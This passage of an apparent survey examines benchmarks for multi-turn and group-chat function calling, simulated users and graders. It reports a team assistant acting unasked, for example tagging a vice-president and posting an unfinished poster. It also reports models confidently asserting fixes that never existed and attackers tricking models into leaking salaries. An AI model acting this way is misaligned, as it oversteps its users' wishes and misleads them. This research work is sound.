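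The definition of success can change a score substantially even when the model's behavior stays the same. On AutomationBench-AA, the business workflow test that replaced the banking tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% with partial credit for the objectives it completed, but it finished every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of workflows. That test's scoring includes no simulated conversation, but the gap was similar on ToolTurns, where Opus 4.8 resolved 69.6% of requests and resolved all three requests in a conversation only 39.8% of the time.

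Results also depend on whether the tools work. Banerjee and colleagues confirmed that a reference solution can reach the required result on every task in CRM-Agent-Bench. ToolTurns has no such guarantee, and in the Samsung example the intended solution was impossible. Its scores therefore partly reflect how well a model copes with broken services. That skill is useful, but a company with a reliable booking system would need it less often.

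Subtracting one of these scores from a single-turn score gives a meaningless result. Opus 4.8 scored 84.8% in the single-turn tests by Patel and colleagues, with calls written in JSON, and 39.8% for whole conversations on ToolTurns, a gap of 45 points. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.5% on the same single-turn items and 81.3% on CRM-Agent-Bench, a gap of 3 points. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 72.2% to 81.3%, which would mean that conversation improved its score by 9 points. GPT-5.4 would have gained almost 20 points on the telecom tasks.

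None of these differences measures the effect of conversation by itself, because the tasks and grading also differ. The single-turn items have no company policy, database or customer, while the conversational tasks require additional work, such as reading policies and completing several actions. The single-turn grader can also reject a call over a harmless difference in format. A grader that checks the final state would ignore many such differences, and a model in a live conversation can sometimes correct a failed call before grading.

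Subtracting one score from another is meaningful only if both measure the same tasks, as in the telecom test with and without a customer. For CRM-Agent-Bench, that would mean rerunning each task with everything the user wants and knows in the opening message. ToolTurns would be harder to convert, because each follow-up is based on the model's earlier answer. Someone would have to rewrite every follow-up for each model as a request that makes sense by itself, and give the judge the same evidence in both versions.

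## What changes when several people are talking?

So far, every conversation has had a single user. When four friends plan the hotel booking in a group chat, the correct call is still `book_hotel(Vienna, Austria, 07-27)`, but the assistant must also work out whose suggestion the group accepted, who makes the final decision and whether the group has finished deciding.

This hotel call comes from DICE-BENCH, which tests function calling in chats of this kind. As far as Jang and colleagues know, it was the first benchmark to combine several speakers with several rounds of requests.

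### How DICE-BENCH makes a group chat

The benchmark has 1,607 chats with two to four speakers and one to four rounds. Each round is a stretch of discussion that leads to one function call. No real group wrote any of the chats. Jang and colleagues generated them by working backwards from the answers:

1. They linked 124 everyday functions in a graph, where a link means that one function builds on another's result or context. From this graph they drew a chain of one to four functions, one per round.
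2. A language model chose the argument values for each call.
3. Several language models, each with its own persona, wrote a chat around those values in messages of one short sentence. Another model decided who spoke next.
4. A model made up the function's result, which the next round could refer to.

This produced 1,800 chats, and the researchers removed 193 of them after automatic checks and their own reading. The model under test gets the finished chat and the function descriptions, and has to write the calls. It adds no messages to the chat, and it doesn't have to determine whether to help, because somebody in the group has already addressed the assistant.

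### A score for scattered details

Jang and colleagues also propose a formula for how widely a chat scatters the details of a call:

DICE = min(|S≠0|, T) · √(|S| · T) / Σ ln(1 + e² · Sᵢ)

*T* is the number of distinct items the model has to find, which is four for the hotel call (the function and its three arguments). |S| is the number of messages, Sᵢ is the number of those items that message *i* mentions, and |S≠0| is the number of messages that mention at least one item. GPT-4o-mini counts the mentions.

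| Hotel chat | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One message with all four items | 1 × √4 ÷ 3.42 | 0.58 |
| Eight messages, four of them with one item each | 4 × √32 ÷ 8.51 | 2.66 |
| Eight messages with one item each, so every item comes up twice | 4 × √32 ÷ 17.02 | 1.33 |
| Sixteen messages, four of them with one item each | 4 × √64 ÷ 8.51 | 3.76 |

Spreading the items out raises the score and repeating them lowers it, as intended. But the last chat only adds eight irrelevant messages to the second, and its score is 41% higher. The numerator contains the square root of the number of messages, so longer chats score higher even if the extra messages are idle talk. Jang and colleagues write that a logarithm in the numerator separates scattering from length, but the logarithm is in the denominator.

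The formula also doesn't account for who sends each message, so one person who sends eight messages gets the same score as four friends who send two each.

Of the eight older benchmarks that Jang and colleagues scored, seven fall between 0.54 and 0.79. Any single message with three to thirteen items scores about that much under the formula, so these scores mostly show that the tests put everything in one message. API-Bank, which includes conversations with one user, scores 1.63, and DICE-BENCH scores 3.64.

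### Why are the later rounds harder?

The table shows four of the stronger models among the 19 that Jang and colleagues tested, none of them reasoning models. It also shows how people did on a sample of 311 chats.

| | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE score | 1.42 | 3.25 | 4.55 | 5.36 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 74.5% | 59.4% | 59.4% | 58.7% |
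| Phi4-15B | 71.3% | 57.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 56.3% | 55.8% | 54.6% |
| People | 80.5% | 69.1% | 51.9% | 49.3% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that models do worse because the details are more scattered, not because the chats are longer. The DICE score can't support that conclusion, since it rises with length. Joining separate one-round chats end to end would multiply the score by the number of chats, giving about 2.8, 4.3 and 5.7 for two, three and four rounds. The real scores are close to these, so the details within each round may be no more scattered in the long chats than in the short ones.

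The models' results don't follow the score closely either. GPT-4o loses 13 points between one round and two, then less than 2 points over the next two rounds, although the score keeps rising. The other three models show the same pattern. The larger drop at the second round may occur because a call can now depend on the result of an earlier one.

Human accuracy correlates much more strongly with the score, at −0.98, but that figure comes from only four data points. The number of rounds alone correlates with human accuracy almost as strongly, at −0.97.

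People also found the long chats hard, which suggests that part of the difficulty comes from the test items themselves. In the final check, the researchers kept any chat that met at least 10 of 15 criteria. One criterion was that a reader could infer the function and its arguments from the chat, so a chat could fail that one and still enter the benchmark.

The scoring may explain the rest of the human decline. The human results all correspond to whole numbers of chats (66 of 82, 56 of 81, 40 of 77 and 35 of 71), but some of the models' results don't. Qwen2.5-7B's score for one round, for example, works out to 225.5 of 425 chats. Models therefore seem to have received partial credit, while people may have had to get everything in a chat right. If so, a person who gets 80.5% of calls right would complete about 65%, 52% and 42% of chats with two, three and four calls, which is close to the actual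 results. It would also be unfair to compare GPT-4o's score with people's in the longest chats, where it has an apparent ten-point lead.

Adding speakers made almost no difference. GPT-4o scored 61.2% with two speakers, 62.3% with three and 62.4% with four, and 13 of the 19 models did better with four speakers than with two. The kind of discussion mattered more, with models doing worse when the speakers were arguing to win. Jang and colleagues attribute this to how often people changed their positions.

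ToolACE-8B, which is specialised for function calling, scored 2.5% on one-round chats and below 1% on longer ones. Jang and colleagues suspect that specialised models have learned to expect a single instruction, but EXAONE 3.5, a general-purpose model, scored just as badly. The researchers also acknowledge that some models got no credit for giving the right content in the wrong format. These very low scores are therefore poor evidence about whether a model can follow a group chat.

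DICE-BENCH shows that models from 2024 and early 2025 made many mistakes when they had to extract function calls from long chats. But it has no version that presents the same calls as complete requests, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from having several speakers, or from conversation at all.

### Who said what

In the hotel chat, the function call is the same no matter who mentions Vienna. But if someone wrote "book my usual room", the model would need to know who wrote it to book the right room.

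Models have no built-in way to tell users apart. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that chat interfaces normally have one user role. An application has to put everyone's messages into that role with their names attached, and the model has to tell the speakers apart by those names.

*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems remember who said what, using generated workplace chats with about 120,000 messages and questions that each come from a particular member of the group. The right answer can depend on who is asking, because a word like "token" can mean a piece of text to someone who works on language models and a login credential to someone who designs systems.

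A history that long won't fit into a model's input, so a system has to search it or keep notes. The researchers compared five memory systems, which extract and organise information as messages arrive, with simpler methods such as BM25, a standard keyword search over the original messages.

| System | All questions | Decisions that changed | Terms that depend on the asker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 46.0% | 17.8% | 37.7% |
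| BM25 keyword search | 43.2% | 25.2% | 14.2% |
| HippoRAG | 39.7% | 27.1% | 30.2% |
| A-Mem | 35.1% | 22.4% | 26.4% |
| MemGPT | 28.2% | 17.8% | 20.8% |
| Mem0 | 25.7% | 4.7% | 11.3% |

Keyword search beat four of the five memory systems overall, although it takes almost no setup. It was not good at telling speakers apart, scoring 14.2% on ambiguous terms. It did best on questions about dates and on questions that the chat doesn't answer. Its main advantage seems to be that it keeps the original messages, while the memory systems turn them into notes and lose details such as who replied to whom.

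The low scores are partly by design, because the researchers kept a question only if a search-based system had failed to answer it. The memory systems were also handicapped because GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote their notes, while the much stronger GPT-5 answered the questions for every system. The memory systems might well outperform keyword search if a better model wrote their notes.

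Newer models do better when they can search for themselves. *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 140 questions about a workspace on Slack, a team chat service. The workspace has 15 channels and about 3,000 messages, written by people and AI agents while they worked on real research projects. People wrote or substantially rewrote about 70% of the messages. The models could search the chats and the projects' code but couldn't change anything.

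Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, with 80.3%. Four other combinations of a model and the software that runs it scored between 70% and 74%, and the remaining 28 scored below 66%.

In 48 of the tasks, the right response is to say that the question can't be answered and explain why. One such question was about the fix for a problem with a service called OpenRouter, but the group had never had such a problem. GPT-6.1 Sol began with "Yes—the workaround unblocked the runs" and mentioned only at the end that the workaround was for a different problem, with Grok. GPT-6 Astra answered this way on 25% of these tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 8%. Someone reading the answer in a chat can still notice the correction, but it would come too late if an assistant with permission to act had already closed the problem report.

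### When to speak

An assistant in a one-to-one chat can reply to every message, but in a group, most messages are meant for somebody else. *When2Speak* (2026), a dataset for training models to take turns, notes that even a useful answer can interrupt the flow or duplicate what another participant is there to do. Interruptions are more disruptive in speech because people can skim or ignore a chat message, while a spoken interruption uses up time someone else could have had, as *Jarvis* (2026) points out.

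Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well models choose when to contribute in *When Should AI Chime In?*. They had 89 people hold 35 unscripted group chats about research topics or plans such as a weekend trip. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 messages that an assistant could usefully have contributed, and marked the ideal and acceptable places for each one.

The researchers then asked 15 models to place the same messages in a chat. In one version, a model received the whole chat before choosing where to place them. In another, it received the chat one message at a time, had to decide at each point whether to speak, and could not change its decision later.

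| | Someone's ideal moment | Acceptable to someone |
|---|---|---|
| Models, whole chat visible | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Models, one message at a time | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, seeing five messages ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Other people, one message at a time | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

DICE-BENCH gives models the same kind of hindsight, so its scores are probably too high as well. We can't assume the drop would be the same size, because the models that showed it were placing a ready-made message, not writing a call that someone had asked for. Placing the message without hindsight is also hard for both people and models. People who hadn't been in the chats did only slightly better than the average model, a difference that could be due to chance, and the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 32.8%.

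Models usually went wrong by speaking too soon. In the one-message-at-a-time version, 46.4% of their contributions came before any participant would have accepted them, and only 1.0% came too late. Wang and colleagues found that 92.8% of the justifications for speaking in the models' written reasoning were that the message was relevant at that point, while only 0.14% addressed whether it would be better to wait. Laban and colleagues found similarly early answers in conversations with one user. A booking assistant that acts this early might reserve a room in Salzburg as soon as somebody mentions the city.

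Models can learn some restraint. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), Liu, Kuo and colleagues describe GUIDE, an AI facilitator for groups of three people who discuss a policy, divide a sum of money or choose a charity. They first ran 432 conversations with facilitators that followed instructions written by the researchers. A language model then studied part of this record, including participants' feedback, and wrote its own rules. It revised them over several rounds, while another model judged whether each new version made better decisions than the last.

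Many of the 53 final rules are about when to stay silent. For example, the facilitator should hold back while people are exchanging messages quickly and after someone asks another group member a question.

The researchers tried these rules in 462 new live conversations. The facilitator spoke 24.7% less often than before, and participants' ratings of friction and anger fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale. The groups were no more successful at their tasks. They agreed on a charity in 83.8% of cases, compared with 88.2% before, and on a valid division of the money in 76.8%, compared with 84.6%, though both of these declines could be due to chance.

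Liu and colleagues did not assign groups to the two facilitators at random. The second set of participants came later and expected less of AI facilitators from the start, so the new rules may not be the only reason friction differed. The facilitator also had no functions to call. An assistant that stays quiet more often might annoy people less but still miss a request to make a booking.

### Whose instruction counts

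When a single user sends conflicting instructions, the later one normally replaces the earlier one. If the assistant applied that rule in a group where one friend writes "book Salzburg" and another writes "no, Vienna", whoever wrote last would decide.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested 26 models on conflicts of this kind in simulated workplaces. In one test, every colleague has an authority level, and when requests clash, the request from the colleague with the higher level takes priority. For instance, a chief executive wants to halt development of a new AI model while an engineer wants to continue. The tested model has to list the requests it accepts, and it loses points for accepting a wrong one or refusing a right one.

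Given an explicit ranking, several models were nearly perfect. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored 96.9. But GPT-5.4 scored 74.4 and GPT-5.2 only 57.1, so a recent model won't necessarily do this well.

Carrying out the accepted requests was harder when people disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol did so correctly 94.2% of the time when the requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. To test whether the other users' requests caused errors, the researchers gave four older models only the top-ranking person's request. Qwen3-30B improved by 11.0 points and GPT-4o-mini by 5.8. GPT-5.2 stayed about the same, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 7.1 points worse. Competing requests therefore make some models less accurate, while others seem to benefit from the extra context.

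A test on scheduling meetings shows a much clearer effect. Each simulated participant has their own availability, and the model has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend. The researchers ran the same meetings again with a single organiser, who used everyone's calendars to answer for them. When people stated all their availability at the start, this change raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 63.0% to 94.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 66.4% to 89.7%. When they revealed some of it only if asked, the rates rose by 21 and 27 points respectively. Across all four models and both versions, the gain was between 15 and 32 points.

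Of these studies, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of having several people, since the calendars and meetings stay the same. Some of the gain may come from the simulated participants, who sometimes negotiate badly. When the researchers used a weaker model to play them, success fell by 3 to 28 points. The best of the 26 models, GLM-5.3, scheduled 80.1% of meetings with several participants, but it wasn't among the four the researchers also tested with an organiser.

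The result is compatible with DICE-BENCH, where adding speakers did not hurt performance. An extra speaker in DICE-BENCH only adds sentences to a transcript that the model reads once, whereas in the meeting test the model has to question each person, remember who has answered and avoid settling on a time too early.

Other people's presence can also change how a model handles confidential information. In a third test, the model guards data that only some users may see, such as salaries, while other users try to trick it into revealing it. With several users present, GPT-5.2 never leaked anything, but it properly served authorised users only 60.3% of the time. With one user at a time, it served authorised users 99.5% of the time but leaked information in about 32% of conversations with an attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, protected information better when it was alone with the attacker.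 Testing with one user at a time would therefore underestimate how well GPT-5.2 protects information in a group and overestimate how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 does.

All these tests include written rules about who outranks whom or who may see what, but four friends planning a trip have no such rules.

### Assistants in real group chats

Some applications avoid the question of when the assistant should speak by having people call it. *GCAgent* (Meng, Xie et al., 2026) describes a system that ran for more than 350 days in real group chats, where users summon an AI character by typing "@" and its name. Groups with access to it sent 28.8% more messages. Of the million or more characters created, 97% were for entertainment and 3% for practical help. The study measures activity, which failed requests can also increase, and doesn't check whether the practical characters did what people asked, so it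 provides little evidence about reliability.

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, is more informative about tools. The researchers followed an assistant that joined the chats of over 20 teams at a large technology company for five months. The assistant could file bug reports, schedule meetings, create documents and send private messages, on request or on its own initiative. The researchers name Claude Tag, Slackbot and Grok Bot as commercial products of the same general kind, but did not test them.

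They interviewed 17 users from 11 teams. Some found the assistant very useful, and one called it a "lifesaver". Others described actions that were technically sound but unwanted:

- It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, as though an executive would be fixing them.
- It turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody had asked for or opened.
- It offered to set up meetings for people who were happily debating in the chat, so they had to turn down a meeting that neither side had wanted.
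- It posted a link to an unfinished poster that its author wasn't ready to show.

A call that tags an actual vice-president in an existing bug would pass syntax-tree matching. To count the call as a mistake, a grader would need to know how the team divides its work, which the team may never have written down. The assistant's place in the hierarchy was just as unclear. One participant compared the assistant to an intern taking instructions from nine people.

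Qadri and colleagues chose interviewees with both good and bad opinions of the assistant and did not count how often its actions were wrong. Their examples therefore show what can go wrong in a real team, but not how often. Some teams moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats that the assistant couldn't read.

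## Do simulated users stand in for real people?

Google studied real teams, but in most interactive tests a language model plays the user. ToolTurns, CRM-Agent-Bench and the τ-bench family all work this way because testing with people is slow and expensive, and people never repeat a conversation exactly. If simulated users are easier to serve than people, even multi-turn scores are too high, though the simulated users' own mistakes may make some scores too low.

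### How a simulated user works

In the τ-bench family of benchmarks, the model that plays the customer gets a private brief. According to *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), the brief covers the customer's personality and goal, what the customer does and doesn't know, and any special instructions for the task. Under general rules, the simulated user must give details only when the agent (the model under test) asks, never invent missing facts, and continue until it reaches the goal.

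For the hotel booking, the brief might describe a customer who wants a room in Vienna on 27 July and can't remember their loyalty number. A simulated user that follows the rules would ask for a hotel in Vienna, give the date when asked, and say it doesn't have the number.

Simulated users break these rules in several ways. Some give details the agent hasn't requested. Jain and Sandhu describe a telecom customer that gave a name and phone number in its first message. Others invent facts, such as another telecom customer that said it was turning off airplane mode but never called the phone function that does this, so the phone stayed in airplane mode.

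Some simulated users end the conversation too early. Barres and colleagues examined 20 errors by simulated customers in the shop tasks. In three, the customer confirmed a transaction and ended the conversation before the agent could carry it out. In four, the customer left out a requirement, such as asking for a different version of a product if the preferred colour was unavailable. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reports that simulated users typically drift from their instructions late in a conversation.

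### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison with real people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in τ-bench's 165 shop and airline tasks, with three human conversations per task. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout, so any difference in its success came from the customer or from chance.

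The people wrote less and were less polite. The table compares their messages with those of GPT-4o, one of the 31 simulated users.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest another approach ("instead", "on second thought") | 8.4% | 19.1% |

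People also gave less information at the start. On a sample of 50 tasks, they wrote 32% of their words in their first two messages, compared with 43% for GPT-5-mini. In one task, a customer named Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing him typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the agent failed to verify him and asked again. When GPT-4o played him, it gave the same details in full sentences, and the agent found the order immediately. The person needed eight turns, compared with three for GPT-4o.

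When the agent opened the wrong flight reservation, the person replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a reservation that the agent had just said was for a different trip. The statistics on pushback are weaker than this example suggests. Zhou and colleagues counted certain words and phrases across all messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. On the 50-task sample, 1.3% of people's messages contained words expressing emotion or frustration, the same share as for GPT-5-mini.

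GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks when people played the customer. It did better when most general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. An operator who relied on that higher score would expect about 14 more successes per 100 conversations than people got. Success fell below 63.6% with four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to these models' difficulty following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

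The size of the error depends heavily on which model plays the user. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the gaps between simulated and human success rates. The average gap was 17.2 points for GPT-5.1 but only 9.6 for GPT-4o, not much more than the 8.1 points between one group of people and another. Yet GPT-4o's writing style was among the least human in the study. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026), which reused 483 of the human conversations, found that a simulated user can also sound like a person without producing the same successes and failures.

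Some benchmarks also ask the simulated user to rate the agent. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations that people had rated. Its average rating was 1.11 points higher than people's on a three-point scale for whether the agent seemed human, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use the agent again. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did, so its leniency was mostly about how pleasant the conversation was.

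### Which users does the simulation misrepresent?

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with a wider range of people, using GPT-4o as the agent. They recruited participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. To choose the tasks, they ran each of τ-bench's shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%.

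Because of this selection, success with simulated users averages 50%. Participants in the United States succeeded 45.2% of the time. The two averages are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated users always failed, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where the simulated users succeeded 60% of the time.

Some of the first error may come from how the tasks were selected. A task that succeeds one time in five will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵), so some of the "0%" tasks were probably easier than they looked. There were also only three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could shift the result.

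The comparisons between groups of people use all 18 tasks. The table shows results for participants aged 18 to 34. The last column is the average gap between simulated and human success across the six levels.

| Group | Success rate | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
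| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |

The differences in success between countries could be due to chance, but the difference between the two American dialects is larger and statistically significant. Across all ages, speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time and speakers of African American Vernacular English 39.4%. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. A company that tested its assistant only with simulated customers would overestimate success for Black customers who speak African American Vernacular English by about ten percentage points, and could not detect the error from its results.

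Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users to see who was responsible. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but 24.5% of those with humans. The user alone was at fault in 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. The researchers see the human users' errors as the ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance that an assistant will meet in real use.

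That is probably true of some errors, but these participants and those in the study by Zhou and colleagues were acting out a written brief. If a participant misreads the brief and returns the wrong item, the attempt counts as a failure, whereas a real customer knows which item they want to return. Both studies may therefore underestimate how often real customers succeed, and some of the 14-point gap may arise because people are worse than language models at following a script.

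### Do simulated users follow their instructions?

Jain and Sandhu's benchmark tests whether a simulated user does what its brief and rules require, not whether it is lifelike. Each task has an average of 5.7 criteria, and a conversation passes only if the simulated user meets all of them. Seven models played the customer in 375 shop, airline, telecom and banking tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the agent each time.

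| Simulated user | Followed all instructions | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 31B | 84.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| Gemma 26B | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 61.2% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 59.9% | 64.4% |

Changing the model that simulated the user changed the agent's score by as much as 15 points overall, and by 30 points in the shop tasks. Many competing agents differ by less than that, so two scores are hard to compare if different models simulated the user.

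In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user had broken at least one instruction. Most often it gave information too early. This lowered the agent's success rate by only about four points on average, and some models did better. But in successful conversations where the user gave information too early, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls on average and got the same credit despite having less to find out.

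This complicates Zhou and colleagues' explanation for high scores with simulated users. They argue that these users create an "easy mode", partly by volunteering details. If early details hardly help GPT-5.5, more of the gap may come from other differences, such as simulated users following the brief more accurately or wording requests more clearly. Early details might help a weaker agent more, especially one that invents missing values, as some models did in HammerBench.

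Following the benchmark's instructions can also make a simulated user less realistic. A real customer may well open with their name and phone number, which would break the benchmark's rule. The benchmark also misses some faults. In 54 telecom conversations, the simulated user skipped an action on the phone that the task required, but 23 of these conversations passed every criterion. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and applied the criteria, so any blind spots it has could affect both stages.

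### When the simulated user makes the agent fail

Other faults make a task impossible. When the simulated user abandoned its goal, accepted an outcome its instructions ruled out, or stopped too early, GPT-5.5's success rate fell by about 51 points on average. Jain and Sandhu counted 134 such faults in 2,618 conversations, compared with 480 cases of early disclosure.

Voice tests have the same problem. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants, checks for simulated callers who give a crucial detail and hang up in the same turn, or who repeat a request that the agent has already fulfilled. If the agent acts on the repeated request, the final database no longer matches the reference. In a hotel test, for example, the guest would have two rooms and the agent would fail, even though it did what the caller asked both times.

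Careful design can make such faults rare. For *τ-Knowledge*, two people with customer-service expertise checked 194 banking conversations and found only four in which the simulated user's error could have made even a perfect agent fail. Such errors therefore don't explain most of the failures on those difficult banking tasks. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of business tasks, the simulated user broke the turn-taking rules in 4 of 50 tasks, but in none after the researchers spelled out the order of its actions. Changing the model that played the user made little difference to the agent's score on that benchmark, unlike in Jain and Sandhu's tests.

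Evidence from the shop and airline tasks suggests that scores are usually too high when a capable general-purpose model plays the customer, and can be too low when the model playing the customer follows its instructions poorly. This evidence doesn't justify subtracting 14 points from every multi-turn score. Claude Opus 4.6's 99.3% on the telecom tasks may also be inflated, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test people there.

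These studies also don't show whether people would rank agents differently than simulated users do, because each used only one agent with people. A biased simulated user could change a ranking. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users that worked with agents on apps, games and documents. One fault made the simulated user excuse a chosen agent's errors, which changed the agents' scores and order. Four earlier methods for judging simulated users all missed this favouritism, and none detected more than six of the ten faults.

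### Do harder or more realistic simulated users help?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model playing the user to behave more like a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. As intended, it became less polite and revealed less at the start. But it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did and used emotional language less often than before. The average gap from human success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. This result comes from a single prompt tested on 50 tasks, and Seshadri and colleagues found that asking simulated users to be less polite could reduce the error for some of the worst-represented groups.

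Developers also use simulated users to train agents, so they could try training with difficult ones. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made simulated customers less informative by giving each sentence of their replies a fixed chance of being replaced with a marker reading "inaudible" before it reached the agent. The simulated customers didn't know which sentences were missing.

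They trained small Qwen models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The table shows the success rate of the 4-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench's shop tasks.

| Training | Tested with clear users | Tested with 40% of sentences masked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% |
| With clear users | 53.9% | 41.2% |
| With 40% of sentences masked | 47.1% | 39.2% |

Every version of the model did worse when sentences were missing, and training with less informative users didn't help it serve them. Mixing clear and unclear users in training, or gradually making users less clear, didn't reliably help either.

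A prompt telling the agent to ask more questions made it ask five times as often after a masked reply, but success changed by less than two points on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for hotels, restaurants, trains and attractions. Bao and colleagues conclude that the agent didn't know which of the task's requirements were still open. Similarly, Laban and colleagues had found that warning GPT-4o about missing details barely helped.

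The paper's own training method was more successful. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap. Training then compares different attempts that reached the same situation, so it can reward the step that helped instead of the whole conversation. With 40% of sentences masked, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 81.5% of ToolWOZ tasks, compared with 74.8% after ordinary training. But it reached 80.8% when trained by the same method with clear users only, so nearly all the improvement for this model came from the method rather than the difficult users. The gain on τ²-bench was small, and no people took part. The masking also left a marker where text was missing, which real users don't do when they leave something out.

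A more ambitious approach is to train the simulated user itself. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on human conversations, including 2,155 in which people had reported what they were thinking. They also rewarded it for 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as adding requirements late, contradicting itself or refusing to answer a question.

On τ-bench, the agent's success rates with it and with people differed by 6.9 points on average, compared with 18.8 points when GPT-5.5 played the customer. With three leading general-purpose models as customers, the agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of conversations, compared with 63.6% with people. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues also obtained 63.6% with people, using GPT-5.2 as the agent, while Phan and colleagues say their agent was GPT-5.5. If Phan and colleagues reused the earlier human results, part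 of the 20-point difference may reflect a better agent. Real people might also succeed more often with GPT-5.5, in which case a simulated user that reproduces 63.6% would be too difficult a customer.

Phan and colleagues then trained agents with either MIMESIS or GPT-5.5 as the user and tested them in eight environments. The agents trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine unfamiliar users, averaging 29.5 points against 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5, but all nine users were simulated.

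In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) had 283 people compare assistants trained with simulated users to an untrained version, in ordinary chat without tools. When the simulated user was a language model playing a role, people preferred the trained assistant only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the simulated user had learned from real people's messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time. On a separate automated test, the advantage of learning from real messages was largest in creative writing and not statistically significant in maths or coding. Tool use resembles both kinds of task, since a booking has a correct final state but the agent has to learn from the user what that state is.

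## Do the graders of conversational benchmarks mark the right behaviour?

A benchmark's grader can distort scores as much as its simulated user can. The multi-turn part of BFCL uses a fixed script for every user message instead of a simulated user. If a model asks a question, the next scripted message follows whether or not it contains an answer. The grading rules determine whether asking helps or hurts the model's score.

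### How BFCL grades a conversation

The test contains 200 conversations and eight simulated services, including a file system, a stock-trading account, a travel agency and a car's controls. The services have 128 functions in total. Each conversation has four versions, making 800 test items. In the base version, the user gives the model everything it needs. The missing-function version removes a necessary function for one turn, and the missing-argument version removes a detail from one of the user's messages. In both, the script supplies what was missing on the next turn. The long-context version has the same requests as the base version but much more text to read.

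*CAREFUL-Bench*, an audit that Kovalenko and Redchych published in November 2026, describes what the grader does after every turn:

1. It runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another.
2. It compares the two copies, whose files, orders, messages and other visible contents must match.
3. It checks that every result the reference calls returned also appears among the results the model has received so far.

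If the reference contains a call for that turn and the model made none, the turn fails. One failed turn fails the whole conversation.

These rules let a model reach the right state through different calls, and they don't penalise extra calls as long as the state and results still match. A model that deletes a file and recreates it gets the same score as one that left the file alone. But a model that stops to ask "Shall I delete it?" makes no call, so it fails the turn.

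### Questions that earn nothing

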